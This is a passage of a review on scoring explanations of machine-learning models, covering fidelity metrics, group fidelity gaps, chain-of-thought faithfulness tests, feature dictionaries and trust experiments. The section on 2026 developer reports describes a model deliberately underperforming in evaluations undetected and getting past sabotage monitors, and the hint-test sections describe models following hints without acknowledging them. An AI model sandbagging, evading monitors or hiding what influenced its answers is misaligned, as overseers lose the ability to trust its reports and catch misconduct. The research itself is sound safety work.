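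Another way to address the problem is to retrain the model. In ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and co-authors published in 2019, the evaluator uses an explanation method to rank the features of every training and test example. She then blanks out the top-ranked share, trains a new model on the altered data and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on examples with blanks, a fall in accuracy shows that useful information has gone. If accuracy falls no further than after blanking out random features, the method has not found the informative ones.

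The retrained model may not use the same features as the original. Suppose a lender's model relies on a credit-bureau score, and the explanation correctly ranks that score first. After the evaluator blanks out the score and retrains the model, the new model learns to use late payments, which carry nearly the same information. Its accuracy hardly changes, so the correct explanation scores poorly. Retraining measures how much information the features contain about the outcome, which helps a scientist choose what to measure but is weak evidence about why the original model rejected somebody.

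### Do the scores agree?

Shanklin and colleagues use the four-feature model to prove that scores can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. They compare three attributions, each identified in the table by its two highest-ranked features. This report adds the deletion and insertion columns, calculated from the same model. The infidelity column uses only single-feature changes.

| Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Deletion (high is good) | Insertion (high is good) |
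|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.43 |

The best explanation differs under infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Deletion and insertion rank the three explanations in opposite orders, although both use the same ranked list of features for each explanation. The model isn't especially unusual, since restoring a feature never lowers its output, but it combines features in ways that no single ranking can express. Feature 1 matters most when one feature is removed, features 3 and 4 matter most when two are removed together, and features 2 and 3 do best when kept alone.

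The proof shows that scores can disagree. For evidence of how often they do, Shanklin and colleagues rely on earlier work. Tomsett and co-authors applied reliability tests from psychometrics to scores for image heatmaps and found that the scores did not measure the same notion of fidelity. Another group concluded that some fidelity scores "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Those results can come from noisy measurement as well as from scores that measure different things. More samples reduce noise, but they would not make the columns of the table agree.

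Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring faithfulness is incomplete until someone says what the explanation claims. They rewrite eight existing scores in one form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. An evaluator then has to justify each part by how the explanation will be used. Shanklin and colleagues propose three kinds of grounds for this: the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose.

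The Wells Fargo procedure can omit the factors whose correction would lower an applicant's risk score the most. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 points to the score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley calculation splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in the notice. If the lender had misrecorded the applicant's credit use, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

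Ranking reasons by what each correction would achieve avoids this failure. But like any test of one feature at a time, it finds no reason when two faults are present and either alone would be enough for the penalty. Shanklin and colleagues don't choose between the rankings, and they leave two of the three parts of the procedure's score for future work. Their framework makes an evaluator's choices visible and rules some of them out, but it often leaves more than one score to choose from. A provider could therefore try several and publish the most flattering, so the score should be chosen before the results are known.

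### Faithful on average, wrong where the user reads

Even with one agreed score, an average over altered inputs can hide errors on the inputs that matter to the reader. Koriche and colleagues measure these errors directly with what they call relevance error, which for an if-then rule is one minus precision.

Their own explanations are short linear formulas, so they need a more general definition. Let $f$ be the model, with outputs of −1 or +1 when it classifies, and let $w$ be the formula's weights. With the loss $\ell(y,y') = \frac{1}{4}(y-y')^2$, a completely wrong label costs 1. The two errors are

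$$F(w) = \mathbb{E}_z[\ell(w \cdot z, f(z))], \qquad R(w) = \mathbb{E}_z[\ell(f(z), f(x)) \mid w \cdot z = w \cdot x]$$

The fidelity error $F$ averages over every altered copy $z$. The relevance error $R$ counts only copies that get the same total from the formula as the original input, which are the cases the explanation treats as alike.

The researchers prove a link between the two for formulas that use at most $k$ features and are "anchored", meaning that they give exactly the model's output at the input they explain:

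$$R(w) \leq (1+e^{-\sigma})^k \, F(w)$$

In the worst case, all of the formula's errors fall among the copies it treats as alike. With five features and a quarter of entries flipping, those copies make up at least 21% of the total, so an average error of 5% could mean an error of 24% in this region, which is the part the user reads. If half of the entries flip, the region may hold only one copy in 32, and the formula could be wrong about every copy in it with an average error of just over 3%.

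The researchers trained a neural network on each of 16 datasets and explained its outputs for ten inputs per dataset. They compared LIME with two anchored methods of their own, an exact solver and a faster approximation that gave nearly the same results. Every explanation used five features. The table covers five of the datasets.

| Data | Fidelity error, exact solver | Fidelity error, LIME | Relevance error, exact solver | Relevance error, LIME |
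|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| COMPAS | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.070 | 0.137 |
| Adult income | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.094 | 0.136 |
| Postoperative patients | 0.140 | 0.130 | 0.069 | 0.142 |
| Cancer drug response | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.038 | 0.047 |

LIME has a lower average error than the exact solver on four of these five datasets, but a higher relevance error on all five. Across all 16 datasets, LIME's relevance error was higher on 15 and tied on one, with a median ratio of 1.3. Someone choosing between the two methods by average fidelity would often have picked the one that was worse on the part the user reads.

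In all 160 cases, LIME's formula failed to reproduce the model's output at the explained input itself. In 7 of the 80 classification cases it was off by more than 1, on a scale where the two classes are 2 apart. More data did not fix this. On the four datasets where the researchers varied the sample size, the anchored methods did better with 100 altered copies than LIME did with 100,000.

For the anchored methods, though, a low average fidelity error was in practice a good guide to relevance error. The bound allowed the relevance error to be up to 4.79 times the fidelity error, but the measured ratio never exceeded 1.95 and was about 1 or lower on the classification datasets. LIME's ratio reached 5.22 on the cancer data, above the bound for an anchored formula. So a user can put some trust in the average when an explanation is short and matches the model at the case in question, and can check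 both conditions in seconds.

These ratios are averages over ten inputs, and results varied widely between inputs. On COMPAS, the exact solver's relevance error of 0.070 had a standard deviation of 0.130. Any single row of the table is therefore weak evidence, and the consistency across datasets is stronger evidence. The researchers also designed their methods around this measure but ran LIME with its default settings. Most of the altered copies were impossible inputs, so the results may not hold for real applicants.

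### Fidelity gaps between groups of people

An average over people can also hide lower fidelity for some groups. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured label agreement separately by sex or race on four datasets. They explained a neural network and a logistic regression with two local methods (LIME and SHAP) and two global surrogates (a shallow decision tree and a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature). The table shows how many percentage points the worst-served group fell below average fidelity for the neural network.

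| Prediction | People | Groups | LIME | Worse of the two global surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | 2, by sex | 6.9 | 1.1 |
| Law student passes the bar exam | 20,427 | 5, by race | 21.4 | 13.5 |
| Death in intensive care | 21,139 | 2, by sex | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Rearrest | 6,150 | 2, by race | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The law-student gaps were large. If average fidelity were 90%, a gap of 21.4 points would leave one racial group below 69%. The gaps were small on the intensive-care and rearrest data. They were also smaller for logistic regression, at most 2.0 points with LIME and 3.7 with the global surrogates. Group gaps are worth checking for, but they are not always serious.

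The group with the least faithful explanations can be the majority. On the income data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, but the sex with lower fidelity was only 6.9 points below the overall average. Both figures can be correct only if that sex made up about two-thirds of the data, which in this dataset means men.

The size of the gap also depends on the measure. The 20.6-point gap on the income data is for agreement on yes-or-no labels. When the researchers instead measured how well LIME's numbers separated the people the model classed as high earners from the rest, the gap was 3.0 points. For the average signed error, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel, it was 0.8.

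The signed error is still the one that matters to an auditor who compares approval rates. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that an explanation misstates the difference in approval rates between two groups by exactly the difference between the groups' average signed errors. This can happen even when label fidelity is equal for both groups. Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 50% of women, and a surrogate agrees with it on 90% of each group. If the surrogate's disagreements are all denials for men and all approvals for women, it approves 50% of men and 60% of women. The auditor would then think the model favors women, and comparing the two groups' fidelity would not reveal the mistake.

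SHAP had no gap when it used every feature, because its attributions add up to the model's output by construction. Gaps appeared once the researchers limited it to a subset of features, as one would to make an explanation readable. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) judged SHAP less favourably in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, using different scores. For linear models, they counted how many of the explanation's top features were among the model's own top features. For neural networks, they added random noise to every feature outside the explanation's top few and measured how much the prediction changed. If the explanation is good, the prediction should change little.

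They used these measures to test six explanation methods on three datasets. They found SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method that uses the slope of the model's output, more prone to group disparities than the others. This is consistent with the earlier result, because SHAP's numbers can add up perfectly for both men and women while its top few features capture more of the model's behaviour for men.

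Such a gap could lead doctors to trust a model for some patients but not others. Dai and colleagues describe a hypothetical diagnostic model that relies on irrelevant features such as the hospital's name. If the explanations reveal this for men but point to fever and heart rate for women, doctors will override the model for men and follow it for women. The women then get worse diagnoses, although the model has the same fault for everyone.

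Both studies found larger disparities with complex, non-linear models. Balagopalan and colleagues also looked at whether the features reveal a person's group. When they kept only ten intensive-care features that carried almost no information about sex, the gaps in label agreement fell to 0.6 points or less. Some gaps in ranking remained, up to 6.6 points for decision trees, but the reduced model predicted death for only about 3% of patients, which makes the ranking measure unstable.

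They tried several repairs:

- Fitting LIME's surrogate twice, with extra weight the second time on the cases it first got wrong, reduced the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets. Gaps of 1 to 2 points remained.
- Giving the decision tree equal numbers of training examples from each group mostly didn't help, and made one gap substantially larger.
- Training the law-student model itself to treat groups more equally cut the decision tree's gap in label agreement from 7.4 points to 0.8. The gap in ranking rose from 5.8 to 7.0.

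A developer could report the last repair as a success or a failure, depending on the measure. The researchers also simulated an admissions officer who used explanations of unequal quality, and estimated that more than 200 of 60,000 law school applications a year would get a wrong decision as a result. The estimate depends on how much people rely on explanations, and the researchers took that value from experiments on a different task. It is therefore more an illustration of how unequal explanations can lead to wrong decisions than a measurement of how many would occur.

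### What a score report should state

A lender who buys explanations with "92% fidelity" can't tell from that number whether they suit her staff or her applicants. To rely on it, she would need to know:

- whether the score tests labels, a ranking of features or the sizes of the numbers, and why that fits the intended use
- how the evaluator altered the inputs, with the baseline, the width of the neighbourhood and the share of altered inputs that could be real applicants
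- what a random explanation scores on the same test, and the best score that any explanation of that form could reach
- how often the explanation gives the model's own output for the very case it explains
- how often the model treats people differently when the explanation treats them as alike
- separate results for approvals and denials, for the model's mistakes and for each group of applicants, with the number of cases behind each
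- whether the evaluator chose the score before seeing the results

Most of this is for the lender's own specialists or an outside auditor. A rejected applicant could use one line of it, printed under the reasons in her letter: "The model denied 97% of applicants who share these reasons."

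## Explanations from and of language models

A language model can write out reasons for its own output. Suppose the lender pastes an application into a chat system and asks for a decision with reasons. The reply recommends denial and cites two late payments. Reasons and decisions given in the same reply nearly always agree, so fidelity, measured as agreement between outputs, is close to 100% whatever the reasons are. Coverage is also close to 100%, because the system will write reasons for any application. These scores therefore can't show whether the reasons are a true account of how the system reached its decision.

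A reply is faithful if it gives the factors that the model actually used. Many current models write a long text, called a chain of thought or reasoning, before they reply. Developers use this text to check for bad behaviour, so most tests of faithfulness examine it rather than the reply.

### Planting a hint

The most common test gives the model a reason that the researcher already knows about. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it in early 2026 on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights:

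1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer switched to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint, and report the share that does.

Young used 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Five were written: the professor's hint, a claim that the model had chosen the option before, an answer key hidden in formatting tags, a remark about what the automatic grader expected, and an answer supposedly obtained by unauthorized access. The sixth had no text and moved the wrong option to first place.

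In 2025, Chen and co-authors found acknowledgment rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, and 69.7% overall. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8% in Young's test, so the higher rates should not be read as a year of progress. Young used more explicit hints and a broader criterion for acknowledgment, and the provider may have updated the model.

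The rate also doesn't measure how often hints change a model's answer. The table combines Young's acknowledgment rates with the number of answers each model switched. The first and last columns are calculated from those figures, for the five hints that contain text.

| Model | Answers switched per 100 hinted questions | Share acknowledged | Switched without acknowledgment, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
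| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 36 | 89.9% | 4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 22 | 73.1% | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48 | 74.8% | 12 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 25 | 39.7% | 15 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 53 | 68.3% | 17 |

Seed-1.6-Flash has the lowest acknowledgment rate of all 12 models, but Qwen3.5-27B gave slightly more answers that followed a hint without acknowledging it, because hints changed its answers twice as often. For someone who relies on a model's reasons, the last column matters more than the published rate.

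The acknowledgment rate was 79.4% for the unauthorized-access hint, 53.9% for the professor hint and 35.5% for the hint giving a supposed earlier answer. Some of the unacknowledged switches in the last group may not be omissions, because the hint may not have caused them. When Young only reordered the options, answers switched to the target in 186 cases, about 3% of runs. If chance caused that many switches with every hint, it would account for 186 of the 650 switches in the earlier-answer group, and the acknowledgment rate among the rest would be about 50%.

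Most users read only the reply, where the results were far worse. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases and the reply in 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the best rate for its reasoning, mentioned the hint in 5.3% of its replies, while Qwen3.5-27B did so in 79.9%. Young describes the gap as suppression, but the prompt told models to select exactly one answer, and a reply that contains little more than a letter gives no reasons at all. Either way, the gap matters because people who read only the reply don't find out about the hint.

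### What counts as acknowledging a hint

The measured rate at which reasoning acknowledges the hint depends on the scoring method. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for telltale phrases gave a rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases that the search missed raised it to 82.6%. A single language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged every case by whether the answer depended on the hint, which gave a rate of 69.7%.

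The methods' results differed most for the professor's hint. The phrase search and panel together counted 97.3% of those cases as acknowledged, while Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9%. In 883 cases only the search and panel found an acknowledgment, and in 2 cases only Claude Sonnet 4 did. The phrase search can accept reasoning that mentions the professor's view but presents the same answer as worked out independently. Readers of such reasoning learn that the hint was there but get a false account of its role.

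Rankings also changed with the judging method: Qwen3.5-27B came first with the search and panel but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4. Young compared the three methods with each other and not with human labels, so none of them is a proven standard. Hint-test results should therefore be reported with the judging method, just as perturbation scores should be reported with their baseline.

### Leaving a reason out and giving a false one

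The hint test detects one missing reason but does not check whether the reasons in the text are true. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to calling every omission unfaithful. They argue that a model's computation is spread over a large network, so any readable account has to leave things out.

They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, where at least 80% of the affected answers came with reasoning that didn't mention the hint. Then they replaced that reasoning with three dots and asked for the answer again. In many settings the answer changed more than 20% of the time, and in one setting 60%. In those cases the reasoning had contributed to the answer, even though it omitted the hint.

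They also found that a hint can influence a model's answer through reasoning that never mentions the hint. For example, the lender's prompt might include a note that the branch manager wants this application denied. The note could lead the system to describe the applicant's late payments more harshly, and that description could lead to the denial. The late payments would be a real part of the reason, but the applicant would not learn that the manager wanted a denial, which she would need to know to contest the decision.

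To test whether omissions come from brevity, the researchers sampled many answers to each question and measured how often at least one of $k$ samples mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, this rate approached 90% at $k = 16$ for gemma-3-4b-it but stayed below 50% for the other two models. With hints in formatting tags or visual marks, extra samples hardly raised the rate for any model.

A 90% rate over 16 samples is possible even when a single explanation rarely mentions the hint. If each sample independently mentions it with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of 16 does is $1-(1-p)^{16}$, which reaches 90% when $p$ is only about 13%. A user who reads one explanation would then miss the hint about 87% of the time. The experiment shows that the model can produce the missing reason, which is useful to a researcher who can sample 16 times.

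Zaman and Srivastava are right that a low acknowledgment rate doesn't make the stated reasons false, but an omitted reason may be the one an applicant or auditor needs.

### Explanations as worked examples

Explanations also have a use that doesn't require anyone to believe them. Developers put solved examples into a prompt to improve a model's answers, a technique called in-context learning, and can attach an explanation to each example. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, compared explanations from three sources on six benchmarks. The four models they tested, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, were all several generations old by then. These are the average accuracies on four of the benchmarks, with randomly chosen examples:

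| Task | Examples only | With the model's own explanations | With explanations by o3-mini | With human explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic | 67.1% | 87.7% | 91.6% | not tested |
| Spotting sarcasm | 58.7% | 55.6% | 81.4% | not tested |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 72.4% | 71.1% | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| School mathematics | 72.4% | 69.0% | 76.5% | not tested |

On three of the four tasks, another model's explanations helped more than the tested model's own. An explanation by o3-mini can't describe how Llama arrived at an answer, so its benefit doesn't depend on faithfulness to Llama. A provider can therefore show that its explanations raise accuracy, and so are useful for teaching, without showing that they are faithful.

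The researchers also used two automatic measures of faithfulness to choose among the model's own explanations. The first averages three tests, one of which checks whether the answer changes when the model rewrites the explanation to support a different answer. The second checks whether the model switches to another answer when given an explanation edited to support it. Choosing the highest-scoring explanations raised average accuracy by about one percentage point with either measure, but the effect varied widely. On school mathematics, using the second measure raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy by 37 points and lowered Mistral-7B's by 40.

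About half of the explanations counted as faithful on one measure but not on the other. Part of this difference may come from the cut-off, because the researchers counted only the top quarter on the first measure as faithful. If three-quarters counted as faithful on the second, the results would differ for at least half of the explanations even if both measures produced the same ranking.

A more basic difficulty is that the researchers used questions the model had first got wrong, and had it write a new explanation for the correct answer. This explanation can't describe how the model reached its original answer, because the model had given a different one. High scores on these measures show that the model's later answers are consistent with the explanation. Dhaini and colleagues themselves advise against treating any single measure as the truth about faithfulness.

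### What developers reported in 2026

Developers who read a model's reasoning to catch misconduct can tolerate many omissions as long as the reasoning reveals the misconduct, a property they call monitorability. For example, a chain of thought could omit a professor's hint and still reveal a plan to delete files.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that monitorability is lower in GPT-6 Astra, released in September, than in GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over the content of its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes get past the company's monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as describing a "substantial decrease".

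These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. The company found no sign of reasoning concealed inside innocent-looking text, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. The results show that a chain of thought with no sign of misbehaviour is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was for the previous model, but they don't show that Astra's reasoning usually misleads. OpenAI concludes that it needs auditing methods that go beyond reading the text.

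Changes in model design could make written reasoning even less useful. OpenAI's Astra uses a looped Transformer, a network that passes its data through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation without writing anything down. The experts in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worried less about Astra's own reasoning than that other companies would extend the technique until people could not read a model's reasoning steps at all.

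Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that, in interviews about its circumstances, the model often said it cannot introspect reliably. That statement is itself a self-report, so it can't settle whether this is true, but it gives users no reason to take the model's other accounts of itself at face value. The card also lists analyses of the model's internals among its checks on the alignment assessment. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside review of an earlier model's card, explains that a developer would want such checks because monitoring the chain of thought misses any reasoning that never appears in the text. The review adds that the evaluators came largely from the same model family, so they may have shared the model's blind spots.

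### Scoring a dictionary of internal features

Looking inside the model avoids relying on its text. At each layer, a language model represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, its activation $h$. Single numbers in the list rarely have a clear meaning. Researchers therefore train a feature dictionary, usually a network called a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activation as a sum of a few directions $v_i$ from a very large set:

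$$h \approx \hat{h} = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Each direction is called a "feature", which here means a pattern inside the model rather than an entry on a form. Ideally, each feature is active for a single recognisable thing, such as names of cities, and $a_i$ measures how active it is.

A replacement model uses such features in place of part of the original network, which lets researchers trace how the features influence one another in producing an output. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, each show these influences for a single prompt.

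Fidelity regains its earlier meaning here, because the replacement produces outputs to compare with the original's. The simplest score is the share of prompts on which both predict the same next word. Another common score uses the loss $L$, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{replaced}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

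$L_{\text{removed}}$ is the loss after deleting the part of the network that the dictionary describes. Suppose the original loss is 2.0, deletion raises it to 8.0 and the replacement brings it back to 2.3. The score is 5.7/6.0, or 95%. But deletion damages the model so badly that almost any sensible replacement gets a high score, much as "Always approve" reached 95% fidelity. The remaining 0.3 could be the difference between a strong model and a much weaker one, and the weaker model may have lost the abilities that a researcher wants to explain.

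For a single prompt, researchers can also add the leftover error, $h - \hat{h}$, back into the replacement. The replacement's output is then guaranteed to match the original's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is good. To evaluate the explanation, researchers need to measure how much of the influence on the output passes through features that people can interpret and how much through the leftover error.

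Coverage can mean the share of prompts for which a researcher obtains a usable graph, or the share of features with a usable description. Both depend on who decides what is usable and on the prompts, since short factual questions are probably easier to trace than long arguments. A paper that presents twenty clear graphs without stating how many prompts the researchers tried gives no information about coverage.

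### Training a model to explain itself

A dictionary can contain over a hundred thousand features, each of which needs a description. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write these descriptions in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, which first appeared in November 2025. The explainer receives a feature's direction as if it were a word in the prompt and learns to describe what activates the feature. In the main experiment, the researchers trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on published descriptions of the original model's features, then tested it on 1,550 features it hadn't seen. The test didn't cover one of the model's 32 layers because that layer had no published features.

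A language model rated how closely each description matched the feature's published label, on a scale from 0 to 100. A second model used only the description to predict where in a text the feature would be active, and the second score was the correlation between these predictions and the feature's actual activity.

| Source of the description | Match with published label | Correlation with real activity |
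|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 0.41 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 40.1 | 0.36 |
| The published labels themselves | 100 | 0.43 |

The trained copy did better than a trained copy of a different model, which Li and colleagues attribute to privileged access to its own internals. But the slightly older Llama-3-8B did just as well, so being similar to the explained model seems to matter more than being the same model. The high scores also don't extend to Gemma-2-9B, whose own trained copy scored 43 on the first measure.

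The match of 76 in one column looks much better than the correlation of 0.45 in the other, which accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in a feature's activity. The published labels do no better, so even a perfect match with them would leave most of that variation unpredicted.

The researchers then read 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero. In 43.5% of the cases, the published label was wrong or vague. In one of these, the label referred to technical terms for computation, while the explainer described phrases that draw a contrast. The explainer was right, because the feature was active on "rather than" and "not". In another 11% of the cases, the judge had made a mistake, and 18% involved features that were active too rarely to provide enough examples for a description. The remaining cases, about 27%, were plain errors by the explainer.

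The 27% is a share of the worst-scoring outputs, not the explainer's error rate. The paper's text also counts the rare features as explainer errors, which brings the total to about 45%. A user who needs a description of one of those features gets a bad one whether or not the explainer is at fault.

Li and colleagues infer that automatic scores may underestimate the explainer. Their review could not have shown the opposite, because it covered only cases in which the explainer and the label disagreed. The explainer learned from labels of the same kind, so it may also have learned their mistakes, and a description that repeats a label's mistake gets full marks. Suppose, for example, that 100 of 1,000 descriptions score zero and the rest match their labels. By the proportions in the review, about 45 of the zeros are real errors. If the explainer repeats a wrong label in 20 of the other 900 cases,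 its true error rate is 6.5%, below the 10% the judge reported. If it does so in 80 cases, the true rate is 12.5%. Finding out whether the scores underestimate or overestimate the explainer would require checking a random sample of the high scores as well.

Another experiment in the paper avoids this problem because the researchers could check each explanation by running the model again. They added a hint such as "The answer is B" to multiple-choice questions, and trained explainers to predict what the model would answer without the hint. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B predicted the original's behaviour exactly in 83.4% of cases, compared with 58.1% for a trained Llama-3.1-8B and 8.9% for an untrained Qwen3-8B. Hints changed roughly half of the answers, but the untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time.

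This is the same gap that appeared in the hint tests, and a modest amount of training closed most of it. But the setting was narrow, with one hint format and single-letter answers. The training also changed only the explainer, so a person would be reading a trained copy's predictions about the original model.

### Which scores help an ordinary user

Scores for feature dictionaries help researchers compare dictionaries. A loan officer can't use a loss recovered of 95% or a correlation of 0.45, because neither refers to a decision she has to make. Monitorability scores are for the developer's monitoring staff. Users benefit if the monitoring works, but a high score wouldn't make the reasons in a particular reply more reliable.

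The hint test is more relevant to a user's question when researchers apply it to the reply she reads. For most of the models Young tested, a reply that doesn't mention an influence is very weak evidence that the influence was absent. The exact rates won't apply to her case because they come from quiz questions with planted hints. A provider could make the test much more useful by running it on real tasks, with influences that users introduce, such as a stated opinion or an earlier answer.

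Predictions of the kind that Li and colleagues trained are more promising. A user who is told "Without your doctor's opinion, the answer would have been different" can check this, because she typed the opinion herself. She can ask the same question in new conversations, several times with the opinion and several times without it, even if she has no trained explainer. If the answers differ consistently, the opinion mattered, whatever reasons the first reply gave. The method works only for influences that she can think of and remove, which excludes the provider's hidden instructions and everything the model learned in training.

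## Experiments on trust and decisions

A lender can compute fidelity, coverage and most other scores without showing anyone an explanation, but needs experiments with people to learn how explanations affect its staff's decisions. Many experiments measure trust, either with a questionnaire or by observing how readily people follow a model. More trust is not a benefit in itself, because a loan officer who trusts the model more will follow it more often both when it is right and when it is wrong. Other experiments count how often people accept a model's correct outputs and reject its wrong ones.

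### Varying accuracy and fidelity together

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, asked people to play the administrator of a company's social media page. Participants first labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not. They then labelled the same tweets again, presented as "very similar" ones, with a classifier's labels attached. Of the 327 participants, 286 gave usable answers, about 32 for each of nine combinations of classifier and explanation.

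The three classifiers labeled 97%, 76% and 3% of tweets correctly. The worst had the same design as the best, but the researchers trained it on reversed labels. High-fidelity explanations highlighted the four words in the tweet that most influenced the classifier, and low-fidelity explanations highlighted four random words. A third group saw no highlights.

To check fidelity, the researchers cut each tweet down to its highlighted words and ran the classifier again. The label stayed the same for at least 97% of tweets with high-fidelity highlights and for 72% to 77% with random highlights. Guessing would match the original label about 50% of the time, so even the random highlights carried some information about the model.

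| Classifier accuracy | Highlighted words | Stated trust | Followed the classifier into a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | high-fidelity | 2.7 | 36% |
| | random | 2.7 | 17% |
| | none | 3.0 | 6% |
| 76% | high-fidelity | 2.6 | 12% |
| | random | 2.2 | 13% |
| | none | 2.6 | 11% |
| 3% | high-fidelity | 1.9 | 7% |
| | random | 2.0 | 7% |
| | none | 2.0 | 9% |

Stated trust is the average of 19 questionnaire items, and higher numbers mean more trust. The last column, which the paper calls observed trust, shows how often people switched to the classifier's label when theirs was correct and the classifier's was wrong.

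The classifier's accuracy affected stated trust more than explanations did. Every group with a better classifier reported more trust than every group with a worse one. Explanations never raised stated trust. Both kinds of explanation lowered it with the best classifier, and only the random highlights lowered it with the middling one.

The last column shows a different result for the best classifier. People who saw high-fidelity highlights accepted a mistake by it six times as often as people who saw none, although they reported less trust in it. Faithful explanations of an accurate model seem to have increased false trust here. But a classifier that is right 97% of the time makes at most one mistake in 15 tweets, so each person had only one chance to accept a mistake. The percentages correspond to roughly 11 people out of 32 against 2. The participants also saw different sets of tweets, and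 some mistakes may have been easier to accept. The researchers call the observed measure ambiguous and say it needs validation.

They suggest that people follow reasons automatically while labelling tweets but think harder when they fill in a questionnaire. They cite a 1978 experiment by Langer and co-authors, in which people complied with a request more often if it came with a reason, even an empty one. The content of the reason started to matter when complying had larger consequences. If they are right, results from labelling tweets may not apply to a loan officer who has to answer for her decisions.

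Papenmeier and colleagues also conclude that explanations can't trick people into trusting a bad classifier. Their case was easy because anyone who could read the tweets could see that nearly every label was wrong. The study also revealed a weakness in the questionnaire, because people's ratings of how well they can predict a model partly reflect how often they agree with it. The worst classifier always gave the opposite label to the best one, so the two were equally predictable, yet people rated the predictability of the worst at about 2 and of the best at about 3.

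### Explanations that make mistakes look more correct

Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, showed 349 people a neural network's attempts to read handwritten digits. Each explanation was three labelled training images that the network treated as most similar to the digit. If the network read a 6 as a 0, for example, the explanation might show three 0s that looked like 6s. The comparison group saw three unrelated images. Participants rated whether each output was correct, from 1 ("I disagree strongly") to 5 ("I agree strongly").

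In the first experiment, 3%, 30% or 60% of the outputs were wrong. Participants rated wrong outputs higher with explanations (1.82) than without (1.62). Their ratings of correct outputs did not differ reliably (4.73 with explanations and 4.67 without). A second experiment, with error rates from 4% to 28%, gave a similar result for wrong outputs, which participants rated 1.40 with explanations and 1.24 without.

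The effect is real but small. All of these ratings for wrong outputs are still on the side of disagreement, and explanations accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the first experiment. The participants could see without an explanation that a 6 was not a 0. Some of them may have raised their rating because the mistake now made sense to them, rather than because they accepted it. The effect could be larger when users cannot check the answer themselves, but this study didn't test that.

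Trust depended mainly on the error rate. It fell sharply as errors rose from 3% to 30%, then hardly changed up to 60%. In the second experiment, people who saw 4% errors gave the system a higher overall rating for correctness than any other group did, so people noticed a fairly small rise in errors. Explanations had no detectable effect on trust in either experiment.

That conflicts with a 2003 study by Dzindolet and co-authors, which Ford and colleagues describe. Participants used a program that supposedly detected camouflaged soldiers in pictures. They began to distrust it as soon as they thought it was making mistakes, unless they received an explanation for the mistakes. The results may differ because missing a hidden soldier is easier to excuse than misreading a plain digit.

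The researchers were puzzled that people who saw more mistakes rated each mistake as more correct. The average rating rose from 1.23 with 3% errors to 1.93 with 30%. Participants in the 3% group saw only about one mistake among 30 images, so their rating depends on very few images, and a lone mistake may also stand out more.

### What happens when the explanation is wrong

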